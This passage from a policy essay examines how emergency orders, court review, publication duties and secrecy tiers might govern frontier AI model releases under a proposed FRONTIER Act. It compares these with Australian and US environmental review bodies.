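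Officials could still ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would slow the spread and give hospitals time to repair their systems, but it would not recover copies already downloaded. Publishing weights should therefore require a separate decision, based on tests of the model without its safeguards and preferably made after several months of hosted use. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, who benefit most from open models, but weights released too early could not be withdrawn.

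### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that no standard governed the Fable 5 suspension, in an essay summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would set a standard and a timetable, although the Commerce Secretary would make the final decision.

Suppose Heron is on general release and an IVO concludes that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for responding, and may also act without a referral. The table shows the number of days after the developer receives a provisional order if everyone takes the maximum time.

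| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

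A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" of danger. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close to allow this, the Secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing. The order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Instead of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary could, for example, bar new accounts or allow Heron to run only with a particular safeguard.

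At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, runs the hearing, so the developer has to persuade the office it is arguing against.

A final order requires a full written finding, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include an assessment using them. This requirement gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods. The bill could remove that incentive by requiring the Secretary to publish methods before the power takes effect.

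A model could be held for at most 135 days (45 + 90) before a renewal needs a new finding. A developer can shorten this slightly by requesting a hearing early, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that date falls before day 45. If the developer requests a hearing on day 0, the ruling is due by day 30 and the provisional order ends by day 37, which reduces the maximum to 127 days.

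The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Each lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Three renewals could extend the 135 days to 405. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger passes. A developer can apply for early lifting at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days but can quickly reject a repeat application that contains nothing new.

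Four congressional committees would receive every order and renewal within three days. When an order ended, they would learn of it and the reason within seven days. They would also get a summary report at least twice a year. They could question the Secretary but could not cancel an order. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, and suggests Congress might be able to override its use.

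Apart from some constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington, D.C., would then set a schedule within ten days, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment. The Secretary could therefore block Heron for six weeks and let the provisional order lapse without ever having to defend it in an ordinary lawsuit. Fable's shutdown, at 19 days, was shorter than that. But the bill does stop the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

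Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, or up to $1.35 billion over the full 135 days, which the richest developers could pay. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to ten years in prison.

### Australia's 14-day orders

Australia's environment protection orders last for a much shorter time. The head of the National EPA can order a company to stop work, change how it works or take a particular step for up to 14 days, and can extend the order once by up to 14 more days. The company has no right to a hearing first. According to Dellios and colleagues, the agency's head must reasonably believe that the company has broken environmental law or is likely to, and that the breach is causing or about to cause serious damage.

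This was one of the powers the agency still lacked when it opened in July. Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026) reported that new environmental laws took effect on 1 December, the deadline for the last of the reforms, so the orders should now be available.

The Australian power requires an actual or likely breach of the law, while the FRONTIER Act requires only danger. The Australian test makes it harder to use the power against a company just because it has annoyed the government. The FRONTIER Act's test is probably necessary for AI, since a developer could follow every rule and still discover that its model can shut down hospitals.

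Twenty-eight days would have been enough for Fable, whose developer trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. It would be too short for a model that is dangerous because of its basic abilities, but the first order would give the body time to prepare a longer restriction through its normal procedure.

### Why orders should expire

If an order has no end date, a minister can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. When an order expires, the model can be released unless the minister signs a new finding, which legislators and judges can compare with the last one. Renewal will get harder each time for a minister who is punishing a company, especially after the developer has fixed the original problem.

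An expiry date does less to prevent a short, well-timed order. Forty-five days is long enough for a rival to launch first, and a review body might win concessions by privately threatening such an order, without leaving any record.

The opposite danger is that an order ends before the risk does. A Secretary who is friendly with Heron's developer could let the order expire on day 135 without stating that the model is safe. The notice to Congress must include the reason the order ended, but "the 90 days expired" might be enough. The law should require a statement on whether the model is still dangerous.

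Letting someone else decide on extensions would be better still. American judges already work under limits like those of the Australian orders. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Congress could let the Secretary impose the first 14 days alone and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The president can dismiss almost anyone in the executive branch for renewing an order or refusing to, but cannot dismiss a judge.

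### What the court decides

An appeal can be about whether a decision was lawful or whether it was right. In a review of legality, the court checks that the decision-maker followed the law and had rational reasons. In a review of the merits, a court or tribunal hears the evidence and makes the decision again. New South Wales allows some merits appeals. After the state's planners refused the planned Rocky Hill coal mine, a judge of its Land and Environment Court heard expert evidence and also refused it in 2019.

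The FRONTIER Act allows only the first kind. The court could set aside a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The protection this gives depends on how far judges defer to the government on technical questions, and the US Supreme Court has recently told them to defer a great deal.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had approved it after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court threw out the approval because it found too little analysis in the study of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with the board. The majority held that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a study needs and which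 effects it covers. It added that a flaw in a study does not by itself require a court to cancel the approval.

The case interpreted a statute on environmental studies, so it would not directly govern an AI order. But the Court has long taken a similar view of predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, which would include a forecast of what Heron might do to hospitals. Judges would probably not second-guess whether 4 successes in 20 attempts amount to a serious threat. They would, however, decide for themselves what "imminent" means, because in 2024 the Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes.

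When courts defer to a finding, they help whoever made it. Deference to an independent body would protect its experts from a developer with better lawyers, but under the FRONTIER Act it would protect the Secretary, even one who had overruled the experts. Courts can still reject a reason that the evidence shows to be contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A developer that obtained the Under Secretary's contrary advice could argue that the Secretary's reason was contrived too.

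Merits review would be a stronger check on a Secretary who used safety as a pretext. It would also let a wealthy developer rerun the whole review with its own experts while its model went out of date. New South Wales avoids part of this problem by barring merits appeals when its planning commission has already held a public hearing. An AI law could similarly limit the courts to checking legality if an independent panel had heard both sides, and have a tribunal with technical members and security clearances decide again if a minister had decided alone.

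### Who may sue

A developer whose model the government blocks can easily show that it has lost money, but people put at risk by a release would find it much harder to show harm. Federal courts generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a hospital that fears an attack by unknown criminals may not qualify. The hospital also couldn't easily sue the Secretary for ignoring an IVO's warning, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

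This imbalance affects decisions before anyone goes to court, because officials who know that only developers can sue them have a reason to approve doubtful models. State attorneys general would not correct this imbalance, because the bill lets only the U.S. attorney general enforce an emergency order.

Australia lets more of the public challenge decisions. Under its national environmental law, people and groups can bring a challenge if they have worked on conservation or environmental research in the country during the previous two years, even if the project would not harm them personally. An AI law could give similar rights to hospitals, utilities and groups with a record of safety research. Rivals or opponents of AI could use these rights to delay every model with lawsuits. A two-week filing deadline would limit this, as would a rule that a release can go ahead during a lawsuit unless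 a judge stops it.

### The free-speech objection

Language models produce text, and the US First Amendment protects speech. Critics can therefore call a release permit a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts almost never accept such bans. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to take this objection seriously but think a well-designed permit system would survive it.

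Mark and Scher's answer differs for each part of a model. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal judges that an encryption program he wanted to publish for other researchers was speech. Mark and Scher argue that weights are different because they are numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to communicate with other people. But what people write with a model's help is probably protected, and readers have a right to receive it.

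Even if the First Amendment covers models, the government can require permits if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, lets applicants go to court and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts apply a less strict test to a rule aimed at what a model does, such as breaking into networks, than to one aimed at the content of its output.

A rule against instructions for a biological weapon is harder to defend because it concerns content. The government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly written. Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model's weights would similarly give violent groups resources they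 lack.

Mark and Scher's case is weakest on side effects. Safety training can change a model's political leanings, so requiring a developer to pass a safety test may also change what its model says about politics. They expect better understanding of models to reduce the problem, but a regulator has to act before that understanding exists. The body could at least measure these shifts and accept any safeguard that works, without prescribing how the developer trains the model.

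Section 8 meets some of these requirements. Its definition of catastrophic risk is fairly specific, and the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing. In court, however, the developer would have to show that the order was unlawful, and it could have to wait 45 days to get there. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 itself and to the Secretary's authority. It may not cover a company that accepts the law but says the Secretary used it to punish the company for its opinions. Given Anthropic's history with the Pentagon, a developer would need to bring that claim more quickly than any other, so a judge should be able to hear it within days of a provisional order.

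An informal request is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to suppress speech they dislike. But a developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release, and prove that they made a threat.

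## What the body must publish and what it may keep secret

A developer that wants to prove officials threatened it needs a record of what they said, and so does a legislator who suspects that a minister had a finding softened. Requiring the body to publish creates that record. A minister could still phone the head of the review body about Heron. But once the body has published its recommendation to limit access for 90 days, anyone who sees Heron on general release after ten days knows that somebody did not follow the advice.

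The body should publish its findings itself, on the day it sends them to the minister, because a minister who receives them before the public does has time to get them changed. The body also needs to disclose who contacted it during the review, since pressure on testers who are still writing may not show in the final text.

### Criteria, deadlines and registers

Outsiders can recognize favoritism only if they know which rules and deadlines apply. Australia's reform act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) sets out the grounds for declaring a national interest proposal and gives the minister 20 business days to decide on an application. But the sections on these proposals don't require the minister to announce an application, so outsiders may not know when the 20 days began. If the minister refuses, only the applicant has a right to the reasons.

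A public register of cases would fill this gap. The National EPA keeps two registers, one for decisions such as permits and orders, and one for other matters such as fines and court results. Their entries can reveal a lot in little space. National EPA's *Registers of registrable decisions and prescribed matters* lists a 14-day order, issued on 7 October 2026, that told a pastoral company not to disturb land cleared the year before. The entry names the company, the section of the law at issue, the forbidden work and the end date. A second entry records a 14-day extension.

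Registers also let outsiders check for favoritism. In August the agency fined Snowy Hydro, a power company owned by the federal government, 39,600 Australian dollars for missing two deadlines to report an incident. One fine doesn't prove that the agency treats Snowy Hydro like any other company, but several years of entries could.

The registers show less about what the agency chose not to do. If it dropped an investigation after a minister's call, there might be no entry. The minister also decides what the registers must contain, through the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Environmental Protection Agency Rules 2026* (2026). For an AI body, the legislature should list the required entries in the statute, where a minister can't shorten the list.

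An AI register should also record each review from the start. Western Australia's *Environmental Protection Act 1986* requires the state's authority to keep public records of the planning schemes referred to it, so a record exists before the authority reaches any conclusion. The AI body could open an entry on the day a developer hands over a model, then add the deadline, each pause and the outcome. If the model's existence were still a trade secret, the entry could carry only a number until the developer announced the model.

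A fixed publication day would prevent officials from holding back an awkward entry until after an election. Australia's reform act already requires the National EPA to post a weekly list of the wildlife permits it has issued.

### Reasons, dissents and evidence

If the law doesn't say how a review must end, officials can leave a model's release undecided. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes five possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to justify each outcome, including approvals, in writing against published standards. Covering approvals matters because a developer whose model is approved has no reason to demand an explanation.

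Where a minister makes the decision, the body should publish its advice separately. In October 2018, for example, the Western Australian EPA (2018) announced the release of Report 1623, on changing the conditions that ministers had set for four waste projects. Readers could compare the report with whatever the minister then decided. Numbering the reports also helps, because readers who saw a jump from 1622 to 1624 could suspect that someone had withheld one.

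Experts also disagree with each other. In 2017 a four-member committee of New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority split evenly over a plan to mine iron sand from the seabed off Taranaki. The chair approved it with a casting vote, and the published decision included the two dissenters' reasons. Without the dissents, the public would not have known how close the decision was. Opponents later persuaded the courts to cancel the approval.

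Australia's National EPA has more freedom to keep disagreement private. Under its founding act, on the Federal Register of Legislation, the chief executive must consider any advisory group's advice but "may" publish it. An AI body should have to publish such advice, along with any tester's dissent from the main finding. A minister could use a dissent as an excuse to overrule the majority, but everyone could read the argument the minister was relying on. Dissenters who hope to work for the developer should be allowed to withhold their names, though colleagues on a small team would probably guess who they were.

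Reasons are hard to check without the evidence behind them. A hospital learns very little from a report that calls Heron's hacking risk "moderate". It would learn more from one stating that Heron succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts and how uncertain that rate is. Nguyen and colleagues complain that AI test results are often published without any statement of uncertainty, and they want early evaluations to state that confidence in them is provisional. Selective publication can also mislead. METR's reviewers, for example, saw withheld examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it had in the public evidence.

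### Contacts, directions and overrides

The US Clean Air Act exposes political pressure that is put in writing, but officials can avoid exposure by talking instead. Before the Environmental Protection Agency proposes a major air pollution rule, it usually sends a draft to the White House for review. By the day it proposes the rule, the agency must publish that draft, other agencies' written comments and its own written replies. In 1979, however, the agency discussed limits for coal power plants with President Carter and left the meeting out of the public file. A federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that the omission was lawful.

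The planning commission in New South Wales also publishes transcripts of its meetings with applicants and planning officials. Publishing full transcripts would be risky in AI reviews, since testers and developers need to discuss weaknesses that attackers could use. It would be safer for the body to publish a log with its decision, listing who contacted it about Heron, when, and what they asked for. The log should include calls from the minister's office, the developer and the developer's rivals.

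Such a log would have missed the most important contacts over GPT-5.6, because White House officials made their request directly to OpenAI. So developers should also have to report any official request to delay, limit or speed up a release. A company that wants the government's goodwill would hesitate to volunteer this information, but a legal duty would give it an excuse to disclose it.

The Australian minister's register of delegations need not include directions, but the minister may add any other useful information to it, so could publish directions there without a change in the law. Publishing them would be more necessary if the minister had the powers sought by the opposition's environment spokesperson, Angie Bell. According to the Parliamentary Library, she wanted the minister to be able to dismiss the agency's chief executive and give them binding directions.

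The simplest safeguard for AI would be a rule that a direction has no legal effect until the body publishes it. The head of the body could then lawfully ignore a private instruction to release Heron after ten days.

An override needs published reasons too. Australian ministers must publish reasons for national interest proposals and exemptions, but they may withhold whatever they believe the national interest requires and must leave out trade secrets. They must also give reasons for revoking an exemption, but the section on revocation contains no such exceptions, so the public may learn more about why a minister withdrew an exemption than about why the minister granted it. An AI law should at least require the minister to publish how much they withheld and on what ground, and to give the full reasons to a legislative committee with security clearance.

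### Yearly reports to the legislature

A yearly report can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single cases. The Western Australian EPA's *EPA Annual Report 2024–25* counts 20 reports and recommendations on significant proposals, 13 site visits and more than 50 public consultations. These figures show how busy the authority was, but to judge its independence, legislators would also need to know how often the minister rejected its advice and whether certain companies benefited.

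De Mooy wants annual public figures on how many AI models were reviewed, how long each review took and what the outcomes were. The body could also publish the number of directions, overrides and paused deadlines. Legislators should also get an answer from the minister. Allens notes that Graeme Samuel's plan for an environmental commissioner would have required the minister to respond publicly to each of the commissioner's recommendations.

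The FRONTIER Act requires much less. From 2028 the Under Secretary for AI Security would send Congress and the president a yearly report on serious incidents, containing only anonymized and aggregated information. Anonymity works badly in an industry with so few companies. If the Under Secretary reported that an unnamed developer had lost control of a model, the public would suspect every developer, and the careful ones would get no credit.

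### Secrets and tiered disclosure

Some information should stay secret. A rival could copy a developer's training methods from a detailed report. Attackers could use the prompts that got around Heron's safeguards, or a list of the hospital software Heron broke into. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Publishing intelligence about a group planning an attack could reveal how the government obtained it.

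Nguyen and colleagues propose defining tiers of secrecy before the body makes its first finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a boundary. The public would see a rating, the developer would get detailed findings in confidence, and only people with security clearances would see the most dangerous details. For Heron, the developer might receive the jailbreak that testers found on day 17, while the description of an unpatched flaw in hospital equipment would be classified.

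Publishing only a rating would protect secrets but not the body's independence, since a minister could have "high" changed to "medium" without anyone noticing. The body should therefore also publish the number of attempts and successes, the main gaps in the evidence and its recommendation. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full classified finding, a short code computed from the text. Altering the text would produce a different code, so a cleared committee could later confirm that it was reading the original.

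Many secrets also need to be kept only for a limited time. Details of a software flaw are much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. The body could set a similar deadline for publishing each withheld passage and require an official to justify any extension.

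Export controls offer a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the test secret. De Mooy points out that US rules have long used public measures, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the threshold and work out its obligations. An AI rule might similarly cover any model that breaks into a standard hospital network in more than 5 percent of attempts, without revealing how testers built the network.

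The comparison is imperfect because a company can measure the length of its own encryption key exactly, but it can't be sure how Heron would score on a secret test. It might sincerely report 3 percent and then hear from officials that the figure was 12 percent. Publishing old tests as new ones replace them would let outsiders check whether past results were fair. Public thresholds also have to bind the government. The Fable directive used export-control powers too, but it was a private letter that cited no threshold.

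### Redacted reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave much of the redaction to the developer. A very large developer would have 30 days after receiving an IVO's assessment to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The public version could omit only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security, or personal privacy. The developer would have to describe what it had omitted and explain why.

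These grounds are sensible, but they could justify redacting most of a report on Heron. The developer could rightly black out the successful jailbreak because it would help attackers, but it might use the same ground to remove the IVO's opinion that its staff had responded too slowly.

The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought went too far. The Under Secretary could also start a review without a request, and would have 30 days to decide, with access to the full text. Researchers and journalists would have no right to request a review, and the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the ruling. Because the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, the Under Secretary would have a reason to leave the redactions in place if a report embarrassed both the developer and the administration.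 A judge or an independent information commissioner would be a better choice to review redactions.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The bill would exempt the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. Developers would probably share more if competitors could not request their files, but the Act already protects trade secrets and properly classified information. The new exemption would mainly stop judges from deciding whether the rest of a report deserved protection. Exempting only the passages that the bill allows developers to redact would be enough.

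The exemption wouldn't cover every email between the White House and the Under Secretary about Heron, although agencies can often withhold internal advice under existing law.

Some important documents would not have to become public even in redacted form. If an IVO concluded that its earlier approval of Heron no longer held, it would send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary, but the 30-day publication rule covers only regular assessments. The rule also doesn't cover the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's repairs were good enough. The public might have to wait up to six months for the next regular report, and then another 30 days for its publication.

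The publication rules for emergency orders have a similar gap. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but the bill sets no deadline. It doesn't require publication of provisional orders, which can last 45 days. A shutdown as long as Fable's could therefore begin and end without the government publishing the order. Congress would have a copy, but customers might hear only the developer's explanation of why the model was gone.

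The developer would publish its own report on each new model sooner, by the day of release. The report would include the company's risk assessments and their results, and knowingly false statements in it would be illegal. But the developer could delay publication if it released the model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received a copy. A developer could therefore release a model to selected partners, as happened with Mythos, without a public report. The bill also has no procedure for challenging redactions in these reports.

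Outsiders would learn a good deal about how a company says it manages risk, and something about whether an assessor agreed. They would find it much harder to learn whether the assessor had changed its mind or a politician had intervened. The bill does not require anyone to log political contacts or publish dissents.

### Five questions for the secret framework

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, and judges the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The table compares the still-secret framework from the June executive order with the FRONTIER Act.

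| Question | June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | NSA director decides; criteria secret | Public compute threshold, with extra duties based on revenue and spending |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days; no published rule on what follows | No review period before release; emergency orders expire, but the Secretary can renew final ones |
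| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Developer and officials choose partners; no published criteria | No criteria for choosing early users |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure | Hearing before the Secretary, then federal court |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No required disclosure | Developer's report by release; redacted assessments within 30 days; final orders with no deadline |

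The bill does best on coverage and appeals. It would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years and publish the conclusion and its basis. But it defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", so a developer could know that the law covered Heron without knowing what would lead to a shutdown.

The bill is hardly better than the secret framework on access. The Secretary could restrict Heron for some groups and not others, and the bill gives no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls the existing list of about 100 approved organizations an industrial policy without accountability, and worries that smaller firms and researchers will never have the standing to negotiate a place. A review body could publish its eligibility rules and the names of those it admits, except any organization that attackers would target for its access.

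De Mooy would let a release go ahead when the review deadline passes unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This rule protects developers from a minister who stalls. It also helps a minister who wants Heron released and can keep the testers too busy to finish. The body should therefore have to publish a list of any tests it has not completed by the deadline.

Any of these duties could fail if officials stopped publishing. De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model assessments. One proposed remedy is a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Another would end the review power unless Congress renewed it. The second remedy is probably stronger, because a president can ignore a notice and dismiss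 most inspectors general.

### Public comment before release

Environmental agencies ask the public about a project before deciding on it. Australia's reform act gives people at least 30 business days to comment on a draft regional plan, which maps where development may go ahead. That is about six weeks, longer than the whole 30-day review of Heron. For changes to some existing approvals, the minimum is ten business days.

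Even a public comment period of ten business days would take up almost half of Heron's review, and most people would have little to say about a model they couldn't use. Asking for comments would also tell competitors what the developer was about to release. Fake comments are another problem. In 2017 US officials received more than 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI has since made convincing fakes much easier to write.

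The public could comment more usefully on the tests and thresholds, before the body applies them to a particular model. The FRONTIER Act already requires public comment on its regulations. Hospital staff could use that process to point out that a test network needs realistic monitoring software, before the question became urgent in a dispute over Heron.

People could comment again at the end of a restricted stage. After hospitals and security firms had used Heron for 60 days, the body could publish a summary of what it had learned, take comments for two weeks, and answer the main points before deciding whether to open the model to everyone. Commenters would by then have experience with the model, and the consultation would add no delay because it would fit within the 90 days. For open weights, the consultation would have to happen before the weights were published.

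The body also needs a way for people to report problems at any time. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit confidential reports of serious incidents. The Under Secretary would have to read reports from developers but could ignore the rest.

### The case against publishing so much

Publication takes time and gives opponents material for lawsuits. The usual example is American environmental review. The White House environmental council reported in 2020 that full federal impact statements took an average of four and a half years, and that final versions averaged more than 600 pages. Critics argue that officials add pages to convince a future judge that they considered everything. A developer could lose its lead over a competitor while the body's lawyers revised a report on Heron.

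Those averages don't show how much of the delay came from publication, since agencies also had to do the studies and work with other authorities. An AI law could reduce the risk of delay by requiring a two-page statement of reasons on the day of the decision and the full report within 30 days, so that the release would not have to wait for the full report. A court could order the body to publish a late report, but could not cancel a decision just because the report was late.

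Defensive writing is a more serious problem. Testers who expect a developer's lawyers to study every line may write that results were "mixed" when they think Heron shouldn't be used in hospitals. They may also stop putting doubts in emails. Publishing every draft might therefore make the final report less honest.

If every draft stayed private, nobody would see what a minister had changed. A reasonable compromise would be to follow the Clean Air Act, which requires publication of the drafts that an agency sends to the White House, but not every draft its staff exchange. The AI body could keep a draft private unless it showed it to a minister's office or the developer. It would then have to publish that draft and any comments received with the final report, subject to the usual redactions. Testers could argue freely among themselves, and a minister who asked them to soften a paragraph would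 know that the public could compare the two versions.

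## How far the environmental model carries over to AI

Environmental agencies have reviewed projects before construction for more than fifty years, but not always well. Australia's federal system has refused very few projects, missed most of its deadlines for years and attached faulty conditions to many approvals. Political control explains only some of these problems, so a government that copied the system for AI and changed only the reviewers' independence would copy the rest.

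### Few refusals and many faulty conditions

The Australian National Audit Office, which checks federal agencies' work for parliament, examined the system in 2020. Companies and other proponents had referred 6,253 projects to the environment minister between 2000 and June 2019. Officials found that 4,038 needed no approval and rejected 10 at once as clearly unacceptable. Of the projects that needed approval, the government approved 1,050 and refused 11, so it refused about 1 percent of the cases it decided.

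The rate seems to have changed little since then. Campbell, a researcher at the left-leaning Australia Institute, counted 226 approvals and two refusals (a solar farm and a coal mine) since the Labor government took office in 2022 (Campbell, 2025). That count comes from a critic's live blog, so it deserves less weight than the audit.

A refusal rate of 1 percent is poor evidence about independence. Another 785 projects that needed approval had no final decision by June 2019. Some were still under assessment, and companies had withdrawn others or let the applications lapse, perhaps because they expected a refusal. The rate could be low because ministers favor developers, or because strict officials deter the worst projects early. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) reports that governments in British Columbia approved 32 mines and rejected 5 between 1995 and 2022. Politicians had the final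 say there too, so a higher refusal rate does not require an independent body.

Individual cases reveal more about interference than approval statistics do. In 2015, Australian officials judged that a company's plan to make up for harm to koalas at a Queensland development did not meet the government's own policy. They accepted it after long negotiations and contact with the minister's office. The company later cited that decision in support of a second weak plan, which officials accepted in 2018 for the sake of consistency. The audit that uncovered the episode does not describe what the minister's office asked for, so the case does not prove interference. But the approval statistics count both decisions as ordinary approvals, and the episode came to light because an independent auditor could read the files. An AI review body should face the same kind of audit.

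Conditions mattered far more than refusals, since 1,034 of the 1,050 approvals carried them. The auditors examined 43 recent approvals and found that 34 had at least one condition that broke the department's guidelines or contained an error. One approval, for a tourism and housing development in Cairns, barred any "significant increase" in young flying foxes abandoned by their mothers, without giving a number. Wildlife carers later reported 426 abandoned young and 334 dead ones. Officials struggled to decide whether the company had broken the condition, and found no evidence linking the losses directly to the development.

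This did not require a minister to intervene. An AI review body would probably approve nearly every model too, so the public's protection would depend mostly on how well its staff wrote the conditions of approval.

These figures all predate the National EPA. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's Clean Energy Investor Group calls for faster, clearer EPBC Act implementation* reports that, as of 1 July 2026, the minister had delegated almost all assessment and approval powers to the agency's office holders. Delegates must follow the minister's directions, so the agency's no-direction clause does not cover most of its project decisions. The National EPA still lists the 2020 audit as the most recent, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of reforms to Australia's environmental protections laws* describes an audit of the new system only as a possibility.

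*Independent Review of the EPBC Act* (Samuel, 2020) examined the same national law and found widespread suspicion of political interference and many calls for an independent authority to make the decisions. Samuel rejected that idea because he thought elected politicians should weigh competing values. He preferred to publish the reasons for each decision and have independent experts advise on whether the decision-maker had adequate information. Published reasons would help, but they might not have revealed the contact over the koalas.

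### How well reviewers predict harm

*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) compared predictions in impact statements with what happened after construction. On a scale where 100 percent is an exact match, the predictions that were specific enough to test averaged 44 percent. The average was 33 percent where the damage was worse than predicted and 53 percent for the rest. The second group includes predictions that were exactly right, which raises its average, so the gap may not mean that companies' consultants play down harm.

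British results look better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covered 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could not check 377, mainly because the data were missing or the predictions were too vague. They rated 79 percent of the rest accurate or nearly accurate, and found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. This percentage is hard to compare with Buckley's results, which measured how close predictions came to the actual impacts.

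EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often get its size wrong. They also tend to leave uncertainty out of their reports, partly to look confident and avoid challenges.

Forecasts of benefits can be badly wrong too. Among the British Columbia mines with enough data, production fell 77 percent short of the companies' forecasts and employment 82 percent short. Part of the gap comes from delays, because the researchers counted a mine as producing nothing until it opened.

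This matters for the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risk. With $40 billion in promised benefits and a possible $200 billion disaster, Heron passes if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. If the benefits fell 77 percent short, that limit would drop to 4.6 percent. The review body should therefore estimate the benefits itself.

None of these studies compared independent reviewers with politically controlled ones. They show how difficult prediction is, but not whether independence improves it.

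### How long approval takes

Between 2014 and 2019, mines and other resource projects took an average of 1,009 days to get through Australia's federal process. Samuel found that the companies were responsible for more than 70 percent of that time, because they were collecting data or had shelved their projects for commercial reasons. The average leaves out court challenges, but outsiders never brought more than eight judicial reviews in a year.

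The government was also slow, making only 5 percent of its key decisions on time in 2018–19. It then spent an extra $25 million to clear the backlog, and the share of decisions made on time rose from 19 percent at the end of 2019 to 97 percent by September 2020. Ministers and their officials still made the decisions, so the improvement came from money and attention rather than independence. It may have had a downside, since the Australian National Audit Office reports that the department stopped work on a system for checking the quality of its decisions because it was concentrating on deadlines.

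American reviews are also usually faster than the often-quoted average of four and a half years, which a few extremely slow cases pull up. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 99 percent of federal environmental reviews use shorter procedures than a full impact statement. The council did not identify the causes of delays, and agencies did not consistently record when they had paused work.

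Projects are often delayed for reasons other than approval. In British Columbia, 20 of 27 approved mines opened late or had not opened, and companies cited regulation as a factor in only three cases. They more often cited low commodity prices and other economic problems. However, *Does regulation delay mines?* measured only what happened after environmental approval, and relied on the reasons companies gave in public.

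Delay can also hurt the environment. In 2025 HSF Kramer looked at 89 renewable energy projects in three Australian states that had entered the federal process since 2023 and needed approval. Only one had a final decision, although some of the others were fairly new.

An independent decision need not add much time. The Independent Planning Commission in New South Wales aims to decide within 50 days of receiving the planning department's assessment if it holds a public meeting, and within 84 days if it holds a formal hearing. These targets exclude the department's earlier work and any time the commission spends waiting for information. Even 50 days is longer than Heron's whole review.

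### Impact assessments for AI

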